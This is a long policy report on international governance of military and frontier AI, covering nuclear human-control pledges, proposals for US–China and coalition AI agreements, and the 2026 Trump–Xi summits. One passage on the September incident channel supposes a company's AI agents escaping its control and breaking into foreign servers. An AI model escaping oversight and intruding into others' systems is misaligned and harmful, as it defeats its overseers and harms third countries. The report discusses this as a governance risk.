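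China suspended separate talks with the United States on nuclear arms control in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. But the two governments had co-sponsored each other's General Assembly resolutions on civilian AI that year, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, went to Beijing in August. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he called the Lima statement the first of its kind by the two countries. According to USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, it was also the first time China had made such a statement.

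The statement was a political commitment that did not define human control or provide a way to check compliance. It also required little change from either side. Chinese leaders have always kept tight political control of their nuclear weapons, and no American president was likely to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons either. The statement was useful mostly because it reassured each side about the other's intentions and gave officials an agreed sentence to build on.

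### The other nuclear powers

Russia did not issue a matching statement after Lima. Three days later President Vladimir Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine that gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons and does not mention AI. Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to transmit launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership. By most accounts Perimeter keeps a human crew in the launch process, but an explicit Russian promise of human control would give more assurance than the doctrine's general rule.

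By contrast, a North Korean law of 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. The law doesn't mention AI, so this may mean only that officers have orders prepared in advance. India and Pakistan entrust the decision to command authorities under civilian leaders, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

Mexico's 2025 resolution gave all nine nuclear-armed states a chance to accept human control as a general standard. It demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) records its adoption on 1 December, just over a year after Lima. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* points out that all nine voted against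 it or abstained.

The United States and China could say that in Lima they had promised human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution covered whole systems. Nuclear powers also tend to resist texts that link their weapons to the goal of total elimination. Both points have merit, but Britain, France and the United States had less of an excuse than China, because their 2022 promise already covered more than the final decision. They could have proposed wording closer to that promise. Instead, references to human control dropped out of the drafts at the NPT review conference a few months later.

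There is little sign that any government has used the Lima statement to judge another's conduct. Mexico's resolution came closest to extending the statement's principle to all countries, but neither government that had agreed to the principle in Lima voted for the resolution. In 1963, by contrast, the two superpowers promised to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and within a month their promises led to a unanimous resolution that both supported.

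### Whether others followed

China's change of position is the best evidence that a pledge by a few countries can lead another to follow. The United States, Britain and France made their pledge in 2022, American officials asked China to match it, and China accepted part of it in 2024. Yet China had refused the broader Seoul text, which dozens of governments supported. It agreed to narrower wording in direct talks with the United States, as an equal, an option that a smaller country with no summit to attend would not have had.

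The growth of the American declaration from 47 to 58 endorsers is weaker evidence, because it does not show that any army behaves differently. As with the NPT, the states most willing to join were often those that had least to change. Published changes to a government's testing or targeting procedures would be better evidence.

The votes also suggest that the United States has less influence over other countries' declared positions than it had over the nuclear choices of South Korea or Taiwan. When it turned against the autonomous weapons resolution in 2025, votes in favour fell only from 166 to 164, and its NATO allies did not join it in voting against. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports similar support in 2026. American disapproval may have mattered more at A Coruña, where governments had to put their names to a list, than in the Assembly,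 where voting with the majority was easier.

The declarations have not created a customary rule against autonomous weapons or a general duty to keep humans in military decisions. Russia has objected openly and repeatedly, and the United States and Israel, both leading developers of such weapons, also oppose binding rules. The case is stronger for a narrower rule that a human must make the decision to use a nuclear weapon, because no state is known to have handed that decision to a machine. But governments have strong non-legal reasons to leave the decision to humans, and hardly any nuclear-armed state has said that the law requires it.

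## Proposals for a great-power agreement on frontier AI, 2023–2026

Countries that refused to endorse the declarations on military AI lost nothing by staying out. Since 2023, researchers, former officials and AI companies have proposed stricter agreements on frontier AI, most led by the United States, alone or with China. The proposals differ most on how to treat a country that refuses to join. Under some, members would leave it alone. Under others, they would stop buying its products or selling it chips, and one proposal would allow them to destroy its data centres as a last resort.

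### Two presidents first

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (October 2023), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to hold private talks on AI arms control. They argued that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models, so the two had a short time to agree on guidelines. Under their proposal, each president would explain how he assessed the risks, what his government was doing about catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would prepare the next round of talks.

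After that, other countries with advanced AI programmes would join in negotiating an international framework and an agency comparable to the IAEA. Kissinger and Allison thought a global order for AI would eventually be necessary because every country would use the technology. They did not explain how countries without advanced programmes would come under the framework, or how to respond to a government that refused.

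Their account of nuclear history has the same gap. They wrote that Washington and Moscow brought about the NPT because both wanted to keep the bomb from other states, and they mentioned American promises of protection as a way to persuade allies not to build one. They left out the sanctions, the conditions on reactor sales and the threats to withdraw that protection, which did much to stop South Korea and Taiwan from building a bomb.

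Kissinger and Allison also rejected three more ambitious ideas: a six-month pause, an end to AI development and a global regulator. They wrote that each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and that no great power had ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. But a weaker country could make the same objection to an agency modelled on the IAEA, whose inspections are compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons.

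Their best argument for starting with two countries is that two presidents can agree on a text more quickly than 190 governments. They expected AI to advance too fast for the lengthy negotiations that arms control had needed. But that pace also makes it risky to rely on other countries joining later, since France and China took 24 years to join the NPT.

### Trade with certified countries only

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues described a way to pressure countries that had not agreed to any rules. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards for how governments oversee civilian AI. It would then examine each jurisdiction's oversight and certify the jurisdictions that met the standards, rather than individual companies or models. Participating governments would ban imports from uncertified jurisdictions if AI had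 been used anywhere in the goods' supply chain. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

The organization could make both trade rules a condition of certification. A government that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would then lose its own certificate. Uncertified countries would have no legal duty to change their laws, but each new participant would add to the pressure on them by leaving them fewer places to sell.

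Trager and colleagues borrowed from aviation and banking, where similar methods have worked. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other governments supervise their airlines to the standards of the UN's aviation agency. If a government fails, airlines from that country cannot add flights to the United States. The FAA downgraded India in 2014 and Mexico in 2021, and upgraded both after they improved their supervision.

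The banking example is closer to a great-power agreement. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, without a treaty, to write rules against money laundering. In June 2000 the task force listed fifteen non-member jurisdictions as uncooperative, including Russia, Israel and the Philippines. Members told their banks to take special care in dealing with them, and by the end of 2005 all fifteen had changed their rules enough to leave the list. More than 200 jurisdictions now promise to follow the task force's standards, though it has only about forty members. Small states complained, correctly, that a club of rich countries was judging them by rules they had not helped to write. Many governments also passed the required laws without enforcing them well.

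Trade law might limit how governments use certification. Under a 1989 law, the United States admitted shrimp only from countries it had certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted the purpose of the ban but found that the United States had applied it unfairly, partly because it had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four Asian countries. The Appellate Body upheld a revised version in 2001, after the United States had offered talks and agreed to accept other methods that worked as well. By that reasoning, governments could exclude uncertified AI products only after seriously trying to reach agreement with the countries concerned. But the Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, because the United States blocked the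 appointment of new judges.

Deciding which goods to ban would be harder. So many firms now use AI that almost any export could count as containing it. An import ban on that scale would severely punish a small country, but a ban against China would also badly damage the countries imposing it, and they might not go through with it. The plan also excludes military AI, so a government could hold a certificate for its civilian industry while its armed forces followed none of the rules.

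Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) gives outsiders more reason to join. O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, named it after Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI companies and share the technology's benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also coordinate to stop non-members from undercutting either commitment. The plan resembles the NPT's exchange of technology for restraint.

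### A halt that covers everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California, wants governments to stop work on artificial superintelligence because of the risk of human extinction. Its technical governance team drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

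The draft would ban training a new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Developers would have to declare training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and accept monitoring. The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10^23. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the limit for new models. People could keep using existing AI that the coalition considered safe.

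Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a registered facility and let inspectors check how it was used. The coalition would also monitor factories to learn where new chips went.

The agreement would first affect outside countries when they tried to buy chips. Parties would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties, but could normally sell to one another, with the coalition tracking each sale. If a non-party still worked towards superintelligence, the parties could take what the draft calls protective actions, beginning with trade restrictions and other sanctions and extending to sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and attacking facilities.

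The parties could lawfully refuse to sell chips in most circumstances, but they could not give themselves a right to attack. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Self-defence requires an armed attack, or on a broader view an imminent one, and it would be difficult to describe training a model as either. Nor can two states waive the Charter's protection of a third by signing a treaty. The Antarctic Treaty avoids this problem by limiting each party's efforts against outsiders to those consistent with the Charter. To get the Council's authorisation, an AI coalition would have to persuade it that a particular project threatened the peace, and avoid a veto from Russia, France or Britain.

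The military clause follows from the danger that Scher and colleagues want to prevent. If a single superintelligent system could kill everyone, one country outside the agreement would defeat its purpose, whereas the NPT has survived four nuclear-armed states outside it. People who think the danger is smaller or more distant will find the clause disproportionate. The war on Iran also gives a practical reason for caution, because inspectors knew less about Iran's uranium after the bombing than before.

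The draft compares well with the NPT on fairness. The United States and China would stop their own most advanced work before asking anyone else to, and all parties would be under the same ceiling, so India's old complaint that the powers had exempted themselves would not apply. The two countries would still start with the best existing models and the most chips, an advantage no clause could remove. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

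In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single international laboratory with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a worldwide moratorium on all other such work and share the benefits among signatories. A state that did not join would thus be subject to the moratorium but receive no share of the benefits. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis chose not to address whether a moratorium was politically feasible.

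### Rivals and rogue actors

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They assumed that the great powers would keep competing. They argued that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which they could do with covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In their view, this already describes the position of the AI superpowers, so it does not depend on a treaty.

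The second part of the strategy is non-proliferation, which would keep AI that could be used as a weapon away from "rogue actors". Governments would track advanced chips, much as they track nuclear material, and stop smuggling. Developers would protect their models' parameters from theft and build in safeguards against users who wanted, for example, to make a biological weapon. China and the United States could each do these things out of self-interest, because a terrorist with an engineered virus would threaten both.

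This strategy follows the older logic of the NPT, in which two rivals acted on a common fear, but it omits the promises that the nuclear powers made in return. In its third part, Hendrycks and colleagues would have states use AI to build up their economies and armed forces rather than work towards giving anything up. A country such as Brazil, which is neither a superpower nor a rogue, has no obvious place in it and no say in who counts as a rogue. The label is uncontroversial for terrorists, but the countries that control the chips would probably decide which governments it applies to, as the great powers did with the outlaw states in Gerry Simpson's history.

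### What OpenAI proposed

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with power to inspect any project above a certain size. On 13 May 2026, hours before President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Lehane also compared the body to the IAEA and said countries around the world could "potentially participate", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.*

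In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a forum that would set accepted standards and provide impartial analysis of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. It would also give countries a reason to join by supplying the technology to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Countries that did not take part would presumably not receive it, although they could still download open-weight models from other developers.

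This is closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members set the terms for buying their technology, than to the IAEA, which no single country leads. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the arrangement, because it is one of the companies whose products the forum would distribute.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that California, New York and Illinois had advanced safety laws for frontier AI. He expected these laws to lead to a national standard and then to a global framework under American leadership. In that case, American legislators would largely settle the rules before other governments saw them. Those governments might still adopt the rules, since a company that already complies in California can offer the same safeguards elsewhere at little extra cost.

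### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior executives, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) described the aim as being able to slow AI down if necessary. Because the signatories were asking for the ability to slow down, they did not need to specify which countries would have to do so.

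OpenAI answered that it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, turned the request into recommendations for two groups of countries. The United States would use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. Countries with national AI institutes would work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on verification techniques. Countries with neither an institute nor a place in the dialogue would receive the results later.

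Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote much more about other countries and divided them by their form of government. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps that need not happen strictly in order. In the first, companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the problem of verification seriously. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

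China would thus be both a partner in talks and a target of chip restrictions. Amodei's reason, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), is that a Chinese lead in AI would put projects associated with the Communist Party "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". He therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a trusted coalition of the United States and its allies that would share supplies and tighten chip controls, according to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai. His company, Anthropic, describes a favourable future in which "democracies set the rules and norms around AI", and considers talks with China on safety most likely to succeed in that future.

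In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggested that a coalition of democracies should secure military superiority through AI, then share AI's benefits with a wider group of countries that supported its strategy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace. To receive the benefits, a country would have to support one side politically, whereas the NPT required it only to renounce nuclear weapons. The division between democracies and authoritarian states also leaves the position of the Gulf monarchies unclear, since they are not democracies but are American partners with large data centres.

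### Bringing China in

Critics of Amodei have mostly argued about China. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected that the second essay relied too little on other countries. He argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research at once to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would restart development as slowly as possible without losing, and try to slow China down by other means.

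The deals Lifland has in mind include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft and his own group's Plan A. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* outlines Plan A in an account of the views of Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. Under Plan A, the United States and China would prohibit sudden leaps driven by automated research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. Frontier training centres would also publish their model designs and training methods. This would help safety researchers in every country, including those outside the deal, but any government with enough chips could use the same information to catch up. The deal would therefore depend heavily on controlling who had the chips.

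Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thought China would never accept a deal that left it permanently in second place. They advised the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal under which both countries slowed down. Amodei wants to keep chip controls during the talks, but such a threat helps a negotiation only if the other side believes an agreement would end it. Pressure could also backfire. Bauschard warned that if the United States gained an overwhelming lead, Beijing might think it was running out of time and act against Taiwan or the American AI effort before the lead became lasting.

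Most of these writers have thought hard about only one potential outsider, China. Their focus is understandable, because no other country outside an American-led agreement could do as much to undo it. Indonesia and Nigeria appear, if at all, as future customers or supporters.

### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has argued for talking to China about AI without signing an agreement. This approach has several advantages. Officials can warn each other about accidents, explain what their systems are for and learn what worries the other side, without having to verify a promise. A president does not need a Senate vote, and a government that expects the other to cheat does not have to make any concessions.

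Under this approach, countries outside the talks face no import ban, chip embargo or rule written in their absence. But an unsigned understanding also gives them no text to accept and no promise to invoke, whereas Niger and Sierra Leone gained rights by ratifying the Outer Space Treaty. Without a signed agreement, either power can also drop the subject when relations sour, as China did with its nuclear talks in 2024.

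### Starting with the middle powers

In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues proposed that middle powers act before the great powers do. These countries would ban the most dangerous research at home and check one another's compliance. They would then restrict trade with countries that stayed out, increasing the pressure as the coalition grew, until even the United States and China had reason to accept the ban.

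The middle powers have more leverage than the states that banned landmines without the great powers, since the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make equipment and components that the most advanced chips require. But several likely members depend on American protection, and the United States used that dependence to stop South Korea's nuclear programme in the 1970s. A coalition of allies would have to be willing to defy the United States. The plan has one clear advantage in legitimacy, because the countries writing the rule would not be the ones already ahead in the technology.

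### A UN route or several institutions

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI, began with the countries that the other schemes leave out. It found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the major international AI initiatives it examined outside the UN, while 118, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none. It recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue open to all governments and a fund to help poorer countries use AI. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

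Every UN member has a seat in the dialogue, so hardly any state would be an outsider. But the dialogue cannot make binding rules, and it depends on the two leading powers taking it seriously, which is becoming less likely. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined that summer's international meetings, including the UN telecommunication agency's AI for Good summit, and found that the two countries were moving further apart.

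The philosopher Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed a citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both national governments and AI companies. It would give people in Nigeria a say even if their government had none. But the assembly would have no power over data centres, so a government would still have to carry out its decisions.

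In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of other international regimes to explain why one institution may not be enough. A central body can coordinate policy and carry political weight, but it may also be slow and brittle, and stricter rules make it harder to get countries to join. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than leaving AI to several institutions. Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine and colleagues took a firmer view in *Global AI Governance* (2024), favouring strengthening existing institutions because a powerful new one is politically unlikely.

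When there are several institutions, a country outside one can accept similar rules through another. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles on AI. China and Russia are not members, but weeks later they endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text at a summit of the G20, to which both belong. No one had to threaten them, but the principles were so general that neither government had to change anything, which is the trade-off that Cihon, Maas and Kemp described.

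| Author | Who writes the rules | Who is covered | What is done about outsiders | What outsiders are offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison | US and China, then other advanced AI states | Eventually everyone | Nothing specified | A later place in a global order |
| Trager and colleagues | A new international organisation | Civilian AI in every jurisdiction | Import bans and chip controls | Trade, once certified |
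| O'Keefe | US and allies | Members' frontier AI | Joint action to stop undercutting | A share of AI's benefits |
| Scher and colleagues | Coalition led by the US and China | Members, and dangerous projects anywhere | No chips, then sanctions, sabotage or force | Tracked chip sales on joining |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No common rule-maker | Rival powers and rogue actors | Sabotage of rivals, denial to rogues | No separate offer |
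| OpenAI | US-led forum that may include China | Participating states and companies | Presumably no access through the forum | Technology for those that follow the rules |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | International effort with US support | Automated AI development | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
| Amodei | Democracies first, then talks with China | Frontier companies | Chip controls on China | Benefits for the coalition's supporters |
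| R Street Institute | No one | No one | Talks | Nothing to join |
| Amadori and colleagues | Middle powers | Members, and in time the great powers | Growing trade restrictions | Membership |
| UN advisory body | All UN members, without binding force | All UN members | Nothing | A seat, and help in using AI |

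## The Trump–Xi summits of 2026 and the response of other countries

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026. In May they agreed that their governments would talk about it. In September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, according to the American account, they agreed on a rule for military AI. The two governments published matching texts on AI only in September.

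### Beijing, May

Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May was the first to China by an American president since 2017. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke for the United States on AI, told CNBC that the delegations were discussing guardrails. Lawder reported for Reuters that the two sides planned a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors". Anthropic's Mythos model had recently exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and a criminal group with a similar model could attack banks or hospitals in either country.

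Bessent also said that because the United States led in AI, it would use "US best practices, US values" to decide the way forward "and then roll those out to the world", as quoted in Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. He did not explain how. American companies could write the practices into the terms on which they sell their models abroad, or Washington could make them a condition of chip exports, and neither would require China's agreement.

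The Chinese government confirmed much less. On 19 May its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He announced no agenda or protocol. But he said the two "leading AI powers" needed to improve the governance of AI for the common welfare of the international community, so Beijing also saw a special role for the two countries.

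Reports that the presidents had signed an AI pact in Beijing therefore overstated the outcome. Guo described an agreement to hold talks, and Bessent described a protocol that the two sides would set up later. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), dated 17 May, describes the results of the visit as a "consensus" on several issues.

Keeping models from non-state actors would still affect countries outside the talks. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and anyone can download them, whether a criminal or a university in Kenya. If China stopped its own companies from publishing their best models, as it has every right to do, researchers and businesses elsewhere would lose access to models they had come to rely on, and their governments would have had no say in the decision.

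Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with a short list of narrow technical risks, on which each side could share its tools and methods. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two governments trusted each other more. Talks on export controls should proceed separately. If that order is right, the two governments are still some way from having rules they could ask other countries to follow.

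### Washington, September

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports these talks alongside consultations on trade. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, the officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

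Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day, the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
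|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

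The two passages are so alike that officials must have settled the wording together. They differ mainly in the name of the technology. The White House had announced that both sides would call it "super intelligence", but within a day the Chinese government published a text that called it AI. The different name does not change the substance, but other countries may wonder how long the two governments would agree on the meaning of a more difficult promise if they could not keep to one term for a day.

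The two governments promised to exchange views, meet again no later than November and set up a channel. These read as political commitments. Neither government promised to limit any model or weapon, or to act on what it learned from the other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) called the arrangement a pact, but noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

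Some people compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. In 1971, each government agreed to notify the other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that could set off a nuclear weapon, and to announce in advance any missile test aimed beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The AI channel has no published rules on when to warn the other side.

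The United States and China also did not promise to warn other countries. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents escaped its control and broke into servers in Brazil. Beijing might use the channel to assure Washington that it had not ordered an attack, while Brazil heard nothing. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a 1986 convention that requires a state that has a nuclear accident to notify any country the radioactive release may affect, but there is no equivalent for AI.

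The presidents made demands of others on subjects besides AI. Hürriyet Daily News reported that, according to the White House, they agreed in the same talks that nobody should levy tolls on international waterways and that Iran must not get nuclear weapons. The sentences on AI concern only the two governments.

### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Accounts of what they agreed on AI differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. It also reports Trump saying that they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) more cautiously reports Trump saying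 that he and Xi had agreed that having guardrails was good. They could have agreed on that without choosing any specific guardrails, and the Reuters version is safer to rely on.

The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi proposed that the two countries communicate more to guard against security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The only thing "the two sides agreed" on in the readout was to draw up an action plan for their relationship in general. It doesn't mention guardrails or military AI. It reports that Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", so Chinese editors kept his term.

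The rule on military AI comes from Bessent, who described it to CNBC the next day as one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne quotes three versions of it from his interview:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- The technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

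The first of these versions would require a person to take part whenever software chose a target, while the third would let a general order an offensive and leave every later decision to machines. Bessent did not define "major", and "involved" could mean approving an attack, watching it on a screen or being told about it in advance.

Each government could also accept the rule without changing what it was doing. A 2023 Pentagon directive already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and left commanders and designers to decide what was appropriate. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning only autonomous weapons that met five conditions at once, and hardly any army would want a weapon that met them all. One condition was that no human could intervene at any point in the mission, and another was that nobody could switch the weapon off.

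Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. Xi was talking about AI in general, and he could have meant that governments should supervise companies. After Xi met Joe Biden in Lima in 2024, by contrast, an official Chinese summary included the promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's rule would cover much more than the Lima promise, but the public evidence for it is much weaker. As of early December, neither government appears to have published a text of it.

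An unwritten promise can be legally binding, but the judges in the Doha case had signed minutes to read. If the Chinese government denied that there was a rule on military AI, the US government could cite only a television interview with its own treasury secretary. At most, the understanding is a political commitment between two governments, and no published version of it includes an invitation for other countries to join or a request that they behave in the same way.

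The dialogue set up in September was due to meet in November. The leaders discussed AI that month, but neither Xinhua, in its account of their meeting, nor Bessent, in the interview AsiaOne carried, mentioned a session of the dialogue.

### The declaration with Putin

Russia was the obvious country to ask next. It uses AI in its war against Ukraine, it has opposed nearly every UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen that day for a three-way meeting with Trump and Xi. Their statement, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, none of them about AI. The leaders promised to reform the UN, planned to increase supplies of fuel, criticised international courts and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. They may have discussed AI in private, but they did not agree in writing to extend the reported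 rule on military AI to Russia.

Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters. But the three leaders did declare that "the principle of state consent" was of paramount importance, a claim that matters for countries outside their talks, and that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. The United States, China and Russia never joined the Court's treaty, but the Court can try their nationals for crimes committed in countries that accept its authority, such as Ukraine. The leaders were objecting that other governments had made a treaty and were using it against people from countries that had refused to join it.

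India or Brazil could use the same sentence against an AI rule made in Shenzhen. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Reuters that the attack on international courts was the most interesting part of the declaration. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," he said. He was speaking about courts, but governments outside the AI talks have expressed a similar worry.

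### What Trump and Xi want from other countries

The day before he met Xi, Trump told the APEC leaders that he would block any "globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and needed watching, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026).

Trump's administration had opposed international oversight of AI all year. In February Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told an AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The same month the UN General Assembly approved the forty members of its new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States also used its 2026 presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, to ask members not to create any new bodies to oversee AI.

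Talks with China fit this policy quite well because they need no new institution and give neither government a vote over the other's companies. Bessent's plan to spread American practices around the world is harder to reconcile with it. A government that rejects rules made by 190 countries because it did not agree to them has a weak case for expecting those countries to follow its rules. The administration could answer that they would be free to refuse, but that is a good answer only if they can refuse without losing access to American chips and models.

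Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Trump's position with Xi's call for human control. China is more willing than the United States to work through international organisations. It voted for the UN's scientific panel, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Developing countries have reason to be interested, because China presented it as a way to share the technology. The host of a new organisation also tends to influence its staff and agenda. But China has been much more reserved about rules that affect its armed forces, as its abstentions on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear command suggest.

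### The Paris Call and the UN

Ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

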